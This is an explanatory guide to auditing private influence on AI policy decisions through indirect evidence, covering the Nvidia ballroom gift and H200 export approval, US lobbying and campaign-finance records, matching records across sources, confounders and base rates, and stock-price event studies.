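# Detecting undue private influence on AI policy decisions from indirect evidence

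## What undue influence is and what indirect evidence can show

Undue influence on AI policy is private influence on an official decision about AI that works through favours, money or personal ties rather than through argument and evidence open to challenge. Companies and investors with money at stake in such decisions lobby, donate, hire former officials and sometimes do business with serving ones. Most of this is legal, and some of it is useful to government. *Politics and Finance* (Akey, Gupta and Lewellen, 2025), a survey of the research, reports that federal lobbying spending in the United States rose from $2.7 billion in 2000 to $4.4 billion in 2024, while federal election spending rose from $5.6 billion to $14.8 billion. Auditors who suspect that a favour decided a question rarely find a document or witness that would prove it. They therefore rely mostly on indirect evidence, meaning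 a pattern that undue influence would tend to produce, such as approvals that go mainly to donors. Most of their work is finding out what else could produce the same pattern.

A decision about AI chips illustrates the difficulty. The chronology in Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) begins in October 2025, when someone from the White House asked Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to help pay for President Trump's new ballroom there. Nvidia's board chose $25 million, the top tier on offer. The company asked for anonymity, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that month that it had given something. On 31 October Huang said it was up to Trump whether Nvidia could sell its current generation of chips in China. On 8 December Trump announced that the company could sell the H200, a chip from the previous generation, to approved Chinese customers, with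 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Huang had earlier put the Chinese market at about $50 billion, two thousand times the gift.

Under oath in December 2026, Huang said there was "no relationship" between the gift and the decision. A company spokesman called Nvidia's support for the country "independent of any business interests", and a spokesperson for Trump and one of his fundraisers said: "He can't be bought." Some of the facts fit these denials. Trump had just agreed to a trade truce with China, which is a separate reason to loosen chip exports. By Huang's account, Trump also opened the bargaining by asking for half of the revenue, which would be an odd demand if he were repaying a donor. The size of the gift was also not unique to Nvidia. *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, from a confidential donor list, that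 Apple gave the same sum.

None of that rules out undue influence, since Apple may also have wanted things from the White House. To tell whether the decision was a favour or was made on its merits, one would need to know how the administration treated chip firms that gave nothing, what officials were recommending before the gift, and how often a very large company gets something it wants from Washington within two months of a random date.

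### Lobbying, undue influence, capture and bribery

Private influence on policy ordinarily takes the form of lobbying. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024), adopted by its mostly rich member countries, describes lobbying as a legitimate way to bring facts and views to officials. It adds that lobbying can become undue influence when people do it covertly, when they use misleading evidence, or when other interested groups are shut out.

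Undue influence is hard to distinguish from legitimate influence in practice. Kaur and May (2025), in *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking*, define undue corporate influence partly by its aim of putting the influencer's interest above the public's. But people who argue over chip exports disagree about where the public interest lies, so each side would get a different result from that test. Kaur and May acknowledge that a company can lobby aggressively for a good policy. To show that lobbying produced a bad one, an auditor would need to know which policy would have emerged without it, and nobody can observe that. They conclude that it is more practical to look at process and conduct. The definition at the start of this section also depends on how someone won a decision, so an auditor can apply it even to decisions they like.

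Business at OECD, which speaks for companies in the organisation's debates, objects that there is no agreed definition of inappropriate influence and that policymakers should weigh the substance of what they hear, whatever the source. This is partly right, since a chipmaker's case against an export rule may be correct, and an official who accepts it after hearing the other side has done nothing wrong. But the objection helps little when the suspicion is that the argument played no part in the decision. Secrecy is also an unreliable sign of undue influence. Kaur and May point out that officials sometimes need confidential business data, and that openly disclosed lobbying can still tilt a policy, so Nvidia's request for anonymity is only weak evidence.

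Regulatory capture is a condition of an agency or a field of policy, and one decision cannot establish it. The OECD's *Preventing Policy Capture* reserves the term for public decisions that "consistently or repeatedly" favour a specific interest over the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes a stronger claim that the economist George Stigler made in 1971, that industry generally acquires its regulation, which then operates primarily for its benefit. Capture does not require an exchange of favours, because officials who depend on an industry for facts may come to share its views in good faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a process that "need not be a corrupt one". Dickinson and the *Framework* both argue against new AI regulation but disagree about how the industry behaves. Dickinson expects the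 largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, while the *Framework* describes the industry as "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to have lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. Claims of capture are easy to make, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has proposed a demanding standard for proving them.

Bribery is the crime of giving or offering an official something of value in exchange for an official act. A prosecutor must prove the exchange, not just that a gift and a decision both occurred. Much undue influence involves no agreed exchange, but the donor hopes for goodwill and the official remembers the donor's help.

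### Why direct proof is rare

Direct evidence is a document, payment or testimony that shows the bargain itself. Nvidia's $25 million is not direct evidence, because it shows a tie between the company and the White House but not what, if anything, the money bought. People who strike a corrupt bargain have every reason not to write it down, and those who rely on an unspoken understanding don't need to. An official may also approve a licence for several reasons, such as diplomacy, revenue and gratitude, without knowing which one was decisive.

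The people who know most about undue influence are usually the ones suspected of it. Huang described the White House's request fourteen months after it came, in a closed interview that lasted nearly twelve hours and dealt mostly with chip smuggling. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said Huang had described a gift that Trump himself solicited. According to Novaknown, the transcript does not support this, because Huang spoke of "someone from the White House" and said that Trump had not asked him personally.

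Ties between firms and decision-makers are easier to see than bargains, because campaign contributions and lobbying contracts leave public records. Researchers use these records to sort firms into connected and unconnected. A connected firm has ties to decision-makers through donations, lobbying, hiring, ownership or personal relations, but studies differ in which ties they count. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, count contributions from corporate political committees, lobbying expenditure, and the hiring of lobbyists who worked for the Trump administration before or afterwards. Their measure would not count a gift to a ballroom fund, although Akey and colleagues cite research in which firms use charitable donations to build political capital.

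### Information or repayment

If connected firms do obtain better decisions, there are two competing explanations. One is the information channel, meaning that the firms do better because officials learn useful facts from them. The other is quid pro quo, meaning that officials favor the firms because they are repaying past benefits or expect more. Under either explanation, firms that lobby win more often, firms with the most at stake lobby hardest, and shareholders gain from the connection.

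Two studies of one programme show that the same facts can support different readings. When the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, it let importers apply to have individual products exempted. Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, counts 52,745 petitions, of which officials approved 12.90%. Among petitions from firms that lobbied on the tariffs, they approved 22.38%. Yan attributes the gap mainly to information. A small staff had to judge tens of thousands of claims from what the applicants reported about themselves, and lobbying costs money, so a firm that pays for it is more credible when it says that the tariff hurts. In Yan's model, this information cut the economic losses from the tariffs by about 18%. But the model assumes that lobbying cannot change officials' political preferences, so it cannot detect a bought decision.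 One fact that supports Yan's reading is that exemptions covered products rather than firms. Any competitor importing the same product could use an exemption, which made it a poor way to reward a particular firm.

Fotak and colleagues looked for evidence that could distinguish the two explanations. In their sample of 7,015 applications, 14.6% were approved. Each additional standard deviation of lobbying (a typical-sized difference between firms) was associated with a 2.15 percentage point higher chance of approval, which they accept fits both explanations. They then examined campaign contributions under a Republican administration. A standard deviation more in contributions to Republicans was associated with a 3.94 percentage point higher chance of approval, while the same increase in contributions to Democrats was associated with a 3.40 percentage point lower chance. Officials learn nothing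 from a contribution to a Democratic candidate about whether a Chinese component has a substitute. Fotak and colleagues infer that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents.

This is better evidence than the lobbying gap, and it held after accounting for state, industry and the number of jobs involved. It does not quite establish an exchange, because officials might favour firms they regard as politically their own without expecting anything back. Fotak and colleagues also report that contributions had no relation to approvals in the same year's steel and aluminium tariff programme, which the Commerce Department ran with oversight from an inspector general. One contrast between two programmes cannot prove that oversight made the difference, but it is a reason not to assume that a finding about one office applies to another.

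### A school play

A small example illustrates the statistical ideas an audit needs. Forty children audition for a play with 17 parts. The parents of 15 of them help with costumes, and nine of those children, or 60%, get a part. The 25 children whose parents do not help are the comparison group, the similar cases without the suspected tie, which show what would have happened anyway. Eight of them, or 32%, get a part. It looks as though a parent's help with costumes improves a child's chances.

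Now divide the children by whether they belonged to the drama club last year.

| | Parent helps | Parent does not help |
|---|---|---|
| In the drama club | 8 of 10 get a part | 4 of 5 get a part |
| New to acting | 1 of 5 gets a part | 4 of 20 get a part |

Club members get a part 80% of the time and newcomers 20%, whatever their parents do. Keen families supply both the parents who sew and the experienced actors. Experience is a confounder, a third factor that produces both the tie and the favourable decision. In business the usual confounder is size, because big firms lobby more and are more likely to win for other reasons.

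Confounders can be less obvious. In the tariff programme, officials approved about a third of petitions in the first two rounds and under 7% in the last two, and firms that lobbied filed disproportionately in the early rounds. Yan's figures imply that lobbying firms would have won about 15.6% of the time if their petitions had been approved at the average rate for each round. Timing therefore accounts for somewhat under a third of the gap between 12.90% and 22.38%. In the first round, the approval rates were nearly the same, at 33.11% for lobbying firms and 32.81% for all petitions.

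The base rate is how often the suspicious pattern turns up when nothing improper has happened. Suppose that in ten of 100 schools the teacher favours helpers' children, and that a marked gap appears in eight of those ten. A marked gap also appears in 27 of the 90 honest schools, or 30%, for reasons like the drama club. An auditor who accuses every school with a gap accuses 35, and 27 of those accusations are false alarms. The gap is still evidence, because it is more common among the guilty schools, but on its own it leaves a school more likely innocent than guilty.

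An equivalent study of the ballroom donations would start with the whole donor list, 67 donations worth $333 million, and count the favourable and unfavourable decisions each donor received in the following months. The same count for similar-sized companies that gave nothing would supply the base rate.

### The rival explanations

An auditor has to consider several explanations. Akey and colleagues stress that firms and politicians who already agree seek each other out, an explanation outsiders tend to forget. This makes it hard to isolate any effect of the connection. The researchers note that, partly for this reason, few studies have shown that connections change how legislators vote. The table lists the main explanations, with the H200 decision as the example.

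| Explanation | How it would account for the H200 decision | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | Officials thought the sales served the country | Advice that predates the gift; equal treatment of firms that gave nothing |
| Information channel | Nvidia taught officials facts they lacked | Submissions with claims that others could check |
| Shared preferences | Nvidia supported people who already wanted to sell | Officials' positions before any tie existed |
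| Size | Giant companies give widely and win often | Companies of equal size that did not give |
| Reversed order | Nvidia gave because it already expected approval | Dates on which the company learned of the plan |
| Wider bargain | Chip sales came with the truce with China | Concessions to other industries at the same time |
| Chance | The gift and the decision happened to fall close together | The base rate |
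| Quid pro quo | Officials repaid the gift or hoped for more | Different answers to similar requests, according to who gave |

Several of these can be true together. It also matters somewhat that the request came from the White House. A company may pay because it fears a refusal, and then whoever asked bears more of the blame, but the record looks much the same.

### What to audit, and who does it

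Indirect evidence can be used to look for undue influence in three kinds of AI decision: chip export controls, government purchases of AI, and the rules and laws that bind AI companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants or refuses chip export licences, and Trump's approvals of exports to China and the deals with the United Arab Emirates have drawn most of the suspicion. Officials can award government AI contracts with or without open competition. The OECD's definition of public decision-making covers laws, regulations and contracts, as well as licences "involving public funds", a phrase that fits a chip licence requiring a payment to the government better than an ordinary one. Yan lists export controls among the policies that have the same problem as the tariff exemptions, in which the regulator has to rely on what regulated firms choose to tell it.

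The watchdogs vary widely in their power to obtain documents. Inspectors general audit agencies from the inside. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and it traced weaknesses in the tariff programme to understaffing, missing guidance and unverified data from applicants. Congressional committees can question people in public. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows members of both parties pressing Huang on smuggling. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the same committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December. Members of the minority party have less power. In *Wyden and Neal Begin to Investigate Administration Scheme* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), two senior Democrats could only demand that the administration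 keep its records on the Nvidia decisions.

Outside government, journalists obtained the ballroom list. Nonprofits file requests under the Freedom of Information Act. For example, American Oversight's *Watchdog Launches Investigation into Nvidia’s Influence Inside the Trump Administration* (2026) announces requests to six federal offices for officials' calendars and messages with Nvidia's executives. Academics seldom get private papers, but they can compare thousands of decisions at once.

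### The order of an audit

Whoever does the work, the steps come best in this order.

1. Write down the question and the rival explanations before looking at results. "Did chip firms that gave to the ballroom get export decisions they would not otherwise have got?" is a question that evidence can answer either way, and "Is Nvidia corrupt?" is not. An auditor who starts from one striking coincidence has already picked it out of a great many dull ones.
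2. Build the record: every tie, decision, date and stated reason, including the refusals and the donors who came away with nothing. Fotak and colleagues took their contributions and lobbying figures from the 2016 election cycle, about two years before the tariffs, so that the tariffs could not have prompted the spending.
3. Test the patterns against a comparison group. The tests may use stock prices, the timing of trades and decisions, or the rate of approvals, and each has its own ways of misleading.
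4. Weigh the results against every explanation on the list. A finding that all of them would lead one to expect, such as the bare fact that lobbying firms win more often, should hardly move the auditor.
5. Decide what to claim. "The gift came two months before the approval" needs only a calendar. "Donors did better than similar firms that did not give" needs a comparison group, and "officials repaid their donors" needs evidence that the innocent explanations cannot account for.

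## Building the record from lobbying disclosures and other public data

The reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 are the best starting point for a record of ties between companies and US officials. Every quarter, a lobbying firm must report what each client paid it, and an organisation with in-house lobbyists must report what it spent on lobbying. The reports, which Congress publishes online, show fairly well who lobbied and on which subjects, but they contain very little about what the lobbyists asked for or which officials they asked.

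### One company's filing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, filed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June on 20 July. Quartz (2026) gives the sum as $1.97 million. These are the lines of the form that matter most to an auditor:

| Line | What filers must give | What Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | The registrant (whoever files) and the client | Anthropic, lobbying for itself |
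| 12–13 | A lobbying firm's income, or an organisation's own expenses, to the nearest $10,000 | Expenses of $1.97 million |
| 15 | Codes for general issue areas | Seven: computers, science, defence, health, consumer safety, energy and labour |
| 16 | Specific issues under each code | Under computers, 25 entries, including 14 bills and the Commerce Department's rule on AI chip exports |
| 17 | Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce, Treasury |
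| 18 | Lobbyists, with any former government posts | Seven names, no posts |

The entries on line 16 give the subject of the lobbying but not its aim. Anthropic lists the Chip Security Act with the words "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", so a reader cannot tell whether the company wanted the bill passed, amended or dropped. The 25 entries under the code for computers also reappear word for word under the code for science, so an auditor who counts entries to measure effort will count the same work twice.

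Comparing quarterly reports can show changes in which agencies a company lobbies. For January to March, Anthropic (2026) listed only the House, the Senate and the White House Office. Commerce and Treasury are new in the second quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June and that the company scrambled to negotiate, which may explain the change. The Defense Department appears in neither quarter, although both reports list military procurement as an issue and Anthropic was in court over how the Pentagon could use its models. Someone from the company may still have spoken to the Pentagon, since the Act exempts several kinds of contact, including many that concern a court case.

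Line 18 is the easiest to misread. Filers don't have to repeat government posts they have already reported, so the blanks don't mean that the seven lobbyists have never worked in government. In the first quarter, Anthropic gave posts for three new lobbyists. One had been a deputy chief of staff in the House until January 2026, and another had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. LegiList, a website that republishes the filings, also collects the posts from earlier reports. It shows that all seven have worked in Congress or the executive branch, some for Republicans and some for Democrats.

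### What the filings leave out

The US lobbying disclosure form has no field for the official's name or the date of the contact. Other countries ask for both. On Ireland's register, for example, Transparency International Ireland lists each of its emails to officials with the date and recipients. An American auditor needs other sources to find out whether a company's lobbyist reached the official who decided a case.

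Filers also give one sum per quarter, so readers can't tell how much of Anthropic's $1.97 million went on export controls and how much on health care. The Act does not cover grassroots lobbying, in which a company pays to get members of the public to contact their representatives. It also does not cover much of the advice that Washington firms sell. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* describes TurbineOne, a defence AI company that uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for its messaging on AI. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so its fees from TurbineOne are not public.

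Company bosses are also often missing from the record, because the Act counts people as lobbyists for a client only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their time for that client. In June 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate ties to government, OpenAI confirmed that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would meet administration officials and lawmakers from both parties about AI. A few such meetings may matter more than a year of staff work, but they would not make Altman a lobbyist under the Act.

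### How much AI companies spend

Adding up every lobbying filing counts some spending twice. LegiList shows five Anthropic reports for 2025, because the company reported $910,000 for April to June and later filed an amended report with $920,000. The five reports add up to $4.04 million, but the correct total is $3.13 million. Adding a company's own report to those of the firms it hires also double-counts spending, since the company's figure should already include their fees. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* avoids this by counting only the larger of the two figures for each organisation and year. Its total for all federal lobbying in 2025 is $5.33 billion, compared with $6.16 billion from simple addition.

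There is no exact total for AI lobbying, because filers do not divide their spending by issue. Bloomberg Government searched the filings for AI-related words and found that clients paid lobbying firms almost $130 million in 2025 under reports that mentioned them. This figure overstates spending on AI because it includes the whole fee even when AI was one issue among ten, and because the search words included "internet of things" and "smart glasses". But it leaves out everything companies spent on their own lobbyists. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists reported working on AI at least once in 2025, which also points to a broad and growing business.

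For single companies the cleanest comparison uses each company's own quarterly report.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.29 million | less than $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million |

Meta's first-quarter figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) provides the upper limit on Nvidia's second-quarter spending, since it reports that Anthropic alone had overtaken Nvidia. Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the AI labs. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic reported $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000.

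Even these figures are not fully comparable, because companies may choose among three accounting methods. In the first quarter, Anthropic used the Act's definition of lobbying, while Nvidia used the tax code's, which includes state and grassroots lobbying but covers contacts with fewer executive officials.

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 22% from the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But if Nvidia spent less than Anthropic, the companies' own second-quarter reports totaled at most $5.14 million. POGO may have added some outside firms' fees to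 the companies' own figures. If its third-quarter total includes the same surplus of $1 million or more, the three companies themselves reported at most $6.5 million, which would still be a record for the year.

### Why spending is not influence

Lobbying totals measure how much a company paid people to try to influence policy. Anthropic reported its largest sums while it was fighting the Pentagon and then the Commerce Department, which suggests that conflict with the government can lead a company to lobby more. Nvidia reported less than Anthropic in both quarters, although it had won permission to sell the H200 in China the previous December, so ranking the two companies' influence by their lobbying reports would probably put them in the wrong order.

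Nvidia's $25 million gift for the White House ballroom was also about 19 times what it reported for lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and the quarterly totals exclude gifts of that kind. On the other hand, the millions Meta spent on lobbying covered child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI. Some of the money also funds opposing sides. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, by Bloomberg Government's count, largely to protect copyright against the AI companies.

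### What the records of lobbyists can show

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used lobbying disclosures to study what clients are paying for. It tracked the incomes of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator, before and after that senator left office. It estimated each lobbyist's income by dividing the fee on each report equally among the lobbyists named. Income fell by 24%, or roughly $180,000 a year, as soon as the senator left, and it did not recover. The drop was larger when the senator was more senior or sat on more powerful committees.

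A lobbyist's knowledge of health policy doesn't disappear when a senator retires, so the income a former aide loses at that point must have come from something tied to the senator. Access is the most obvious explanation, but a former aide also knows how the senator thinks and what would persuade them, and that useful knowledge loses its value on the same day. The study also measures only what clients paid, so it shows that they valued the connection but not whether senators gave them anything more than a hearing.

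Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied whether lobbyists changed subjects when a member of Congress they were connected to moved to a different committee. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a member if the lobbyist had donated to that member's campaigns. A specialist should keep working on the old subject, while a lobbyist who sells access should follow the member to the new one, and lobbyists tended to follow. They also found a group of specialists to whom politicians of the opposite party listened, so some lobbyists do sell knowledge, but connections brought a more consistent premium in pay.

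Both designs work better for lobbying firms than for companies' in-house lobbyists, because a company reports a single sum for all of them. The change of president makes a similar study of AI lobbying possible. Bloomberg Government reports that AI-related revenue at BGR Group, a bipartisan firm with ties to the Trump administration, rose by 107% in 2025, while the AI lobbying market as a whole grew by 38% in the year to the fourth quarter. But BGR's clients include Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which more than tripled its own spending, so BGR's growth may reflect its clients' increased spending rather than its ties. To separate the two causes, an auditor would compare how the same clients' payments changed at firms with and without ties to the new administration.

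### Election money

Campaign finance records show much larger sums. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, their executives and their investors gave before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to groups that keep their donors secret. The centre, which campaigns for tighter election law, also argues that the industry's earlier giving brought "returns" in Trump's policies. The total establishes how much the industry gave, but the claim about returns needs a comparison with companies that wanted similar policies and gave less.

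The donors have different aims. Leading the Future, the largest network, favours light regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $12.5 million each. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes a gift to Public First, a group on the other side. An auditor should record the aim of each donation next to the sum, since a total that combines both sides doesn't show which side received more.

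Following this money from donor to advertisement takes several steps. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had passed $10 million each to two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, by the end of June. Adding up the receipts of all three committees would count that $20 million twice. But a voter who looked up only American Mission's donors would find hardly any of the people who paid for its advertisements. It raised $250,000 itself and spent $16.3 million, according to a map of the network by the Citation Needed project.

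Public records may not show who gave the money or who received it. The network includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run advertisements about candidates if it avoids phrases such as "vote for". According to NOTUS, a news site, such groups only have to report their total fundraising to the tax authorities once a year. Birnbaum (2026) reports that the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission alleging that Think Big and American Mission hid who received over 90% of their spending by paying new Delaware companies with no public presence. A complaint starts an inquiry and is not a finding against anyone.

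### Who met whom

In Britain, ministers themselves publish the names of the outside organisations they meet. Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption charity, searched these records and their Scottish equivalent for AI-related contacts. Its *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counts 42 contacts with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022, and almost 500 in 2025.

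The rise by itself is weak evidence of undue influence. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and ministers would have talked about AI more often whatever companies did. Sometimes the government wanted the meeting as much as the company did. Records for early 2025 from the UK's technology department (DSIT, 2025) show that the minister Peter Kyle met Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft on a single day to discuss the government's own AI plan. The split of views is more informative, because officials who hear only one side are less likely to catch a misleading claim. Of 103 Scottish meetings since 2022, 63% involved calls for more AI or AI infrastructure, while 9% dealt with risks.

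The records leave out many contacts. UK ministers do not have to report WhatsApp messages, impromptu calls or emails, and their special advisers do not have to report meetings. The published entries also give little detail. Transparency International UK's *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government* (2026) found that departments used an average of 11 words to describe the purpose of a meeting in late 2025, compared with 118 on the Scottish register.

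Departments can also remove records after publishing them. *Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting after Democracy for Sale questions* (Corderoy and Geoghegan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice deleted its entry for a June 2025 meeting between its minister, Shabana Mahmood, and the former prime minister to "correct the record", days after the journalists asked for comment. Blair's institute promotes AI in public services and has received large sums from the technology billionaire Larry Ellison. The ministry had listed the meeting as official business, but it told the journalists that the meeting was party-political and had been listed by mistake. In 2020 a Conservative minister's department removed meetings with a think tank, also citing an error, and put them back after Labour complained. Neither deletion proves impropriety, but auditors should save a dated copy of every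 record on the day they find it.

### Joining the records

Each source has part of the story, and an auditor has to connect them through names or numbers that they share.

| Source | What to match on | What it adds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign finance reports | Committee number; donor's name and employer | Election money, with dates | Nonprofits' donors are missing |
| Lobbyists' own reports of political gifts, twice a year | Lobbyist's or employer's name | Which politicians lobbyists support | Gifts by relatives or colleagues who do not lobby |
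| Officials' financial disclosures | Names of companies and funds | Assets, former employers and trades in shares | Values in wide ranges; many funds need not list what they own |
| White House visitor logs | Visitor's name and date | Who saw whom, and when | Presidents choose whether to publish them; common names |
| Foreign-agent filings | Name of the foreign government or client | Dated contacts with officials | Agents of foreign private companies can often file under the lobbying Act instead |

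Export licences, contracts and comments on draft rules supply the decisions to which the auditor then joins these ties.

Company names are unreliable for linking records because one company can appear under several names. When Fierce Government Relations registered to lobby for Anthropic, it wrote the client's name as "Anthropic", while two other firms wrote "Anthropic, PBC", and the federal database gives the company a separate client number for each firm. Bloomberg Government had to merge OpenAI LLC with OpenAI OpCo LLC, and also merge three Google entities. Ownership records help connect related entities. A California election filing by OpenAI (2026) shows that OpenAI Global, LLC holds 99% of OpenAI OpCo, and that Microsoft is among the owners of OpenAI Global. The filing also lists a committee that OpenAI sponsors, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which a search for companies with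 "OpenAI" in their names could miss.

Inconsistent names also make European records hard to match. The British technology department lists one visitor as "Google - Debbie Weinstein". *Who really has the EU's ear?*, a report by Transparency International EU, found the organisation under at least three names in the meeting logs of members of the European Parliament. When Transparency International UK compared ministers' meetings with the British register of lobbyists, it could match at most 4% of the visitors to the register. Some of the mismatch comes from names, but most of it probably arises because the law requires only people who lobby for paying clients to register.

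The charity's steps work for American records as well, with a few additions:

1. Make a list of the companies, and for each one write down every legal name, subsidiary, senior executive and large investor, with the dates on which each tie began and ended.
2. Clean the records and put each attendee, donor or lobbyist on a separate row.
3. Match on official numbers where they exist. Elsewhere, use software that finds similar spellings, and check the results by hand.
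4. Draw a random sample of companies, search for their ties again by hand, and count how many the software missed.
5. Keep the companies for which nothing turned up.

Missed matches that fall at random mostly obscure a real difference between connected firms and the rest. Searching some firms more closely than others is worse, because it can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 100 firms apply for a permit and 20 of them have a tie to officials. The officials ignore the ties and approve 20% of each group, or 4 of the 20 connected firms and 16 of the 80 others. An auditor studies the 20 approved firms closely and finds all four ties, but searches the 80 rejected firms quickly and finds only 8 of their 16 ties. The record then shows 4 approvals among 12 connected firms, or 33%, and 16 approvals among 88 others, or 18%. Auditors can avoid this by finishing the list of ties before finding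 out which firms were approved, or by having different people record ties and outcomes.

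## Measuring what a connection is worth from stock prices

A record of ties shows which companies have reached the people who decide, but not whether they gain anything by it. Share prices can give evidence of this, because investors who believe that a friendly official will help a company will pay more for its shares when the official gains power and less when the official loses it. To measure the change, researchers use an event study. They pick a piece of news, estimate how the share price would have moved without it, and take the difference between the actual and estimated movements as the value that investors put on the news. The method can detect help that leaves no public trace, such as a politician stalling a bill or calling a colleague to favour a donor, because researchers can observe the share price even when they can't observe the help.

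### The calculation

Kiss (2025), in *Event study methodology in politics*, reviews 133 event studies of political news and divides the method into six steps.

1. Identify the event and the moment when investors learned of it. If a newspaper reports an export decision on Tuesday and the Commerce Department confirms it on Thursday, the event happened on Tuesday.
2. Select the companies, including a comparison group.
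3. Set the event window, the days over which to add up the reaction. Most researchers prefer short windows, such as the day before the news to the day after.
4. Choose an estimation period, a run of earlier trading days that the news cannot have affected. Many researchers use about 250 days, or a year of trading.
5. Estimate how the stock normally behaves. The usual tool is the market model, which fits a straight line to the earlier days: R = a + b × M. Here R is the stock's return on a given day, M is the return on the whole market, a is the stock's average drift, and b is its sensitivity to the market.
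6. For each day in the window, calculate the abnormal return, AR = R − (a + b × M). Add these up and compare the total with the stock's normal variation.

Suppose a is zero and b is 1.5, so the stock usually moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%. On the day of an announcement, the market rises 1% and the stock rises 4.5%. The market accounts for 1.5%, which leaves an abnormal return of 4.5 − (0 + 1.5 × 1) = 3%. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $3 billion of market value.

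The 3% move may be a reaction to the news, but the stock also moves on days without news. Suppose its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary, of 2%. A 3% move is then 1.5 standard deviations. If the returns follow a bell curve, moves at least that large, up or down, happen on about 13% of ordinary days, or one in every seven or eight. By convention, researchers call a result significant only if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Here that takes a move of about 3.9% (1.96 standard deviations), so the 3% move is not significant. The announcement may have been worth $3 billion to shareholders, but one day's price move is not enough to establish that.

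A longer window makes the problem worse, because normal variation grows with the square root of the number of days. Over five days it is 2% × √5, or about 4.5%, and the stock would have to move 8.8% to stand out. Adding companies helps, because the average of 25 unrelated stocks has a normal variation of only 0.4%, so a shared reaction of 0.8% would be enough. But 25 chipmakers tend to rise and fall together, so averaging them reduces the variation much less.

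The steps leave a lot to the researcher's discretion. Kiss found that studies used estimation periods from five to 300 days, often with little justification, and that most tried several windows. Someone who runs five independent tests at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one falsely significant result. Tests on overlapping windows are not independent, so the chance is lower, but it is still above 5%. An auditor should therefore fix the window before looking at the prices, then repeat the calculation on placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened, to estimate the base rate of false positives.

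An event study needs a comparison group even if it also tests placebo dates. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* examines a 2007 US law that tightened the rules on lobbying. Around the event, the shares of 482 companies that had lobbied fell by an abnormal 0.7% over three days and 1.4% over 21 days, while random dates produced no consistent pattern. But after controls for other characteristics of the stocks, these companies did no worse than companies that had not lobbied, so the falls alone did not show that the law hurt companies that lobby. The companies that lobbied most for their size still lost the most.

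### Anticipation

Investors usually have some idea of what the government will decide, and a company's market value already reflects their guess. If an approval is worth V and investors give it a probability of p, the market value includes p × V before the announcement and all of V after an approval, so it rises by (1 − p) × V. If a licence is worth $50 billion and investors think approval is 80% likely, an approval adds only $10 billion to the company's market value, while a refusal removes $40 billion. When investors expect approval, refusals are therefore much easier to see in prices.

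An auditor can turn the formula round and estimate V from the price reaction, but the answer depends heavily on p.

| Chance that investors had given the approval | Full value implied by a $10 billion rise |
|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion |
| 80% | $50 billion |
| 90% | $100 billion |
| 95% | $200 billion |

For most policy decisions nobody knows p within ten points.

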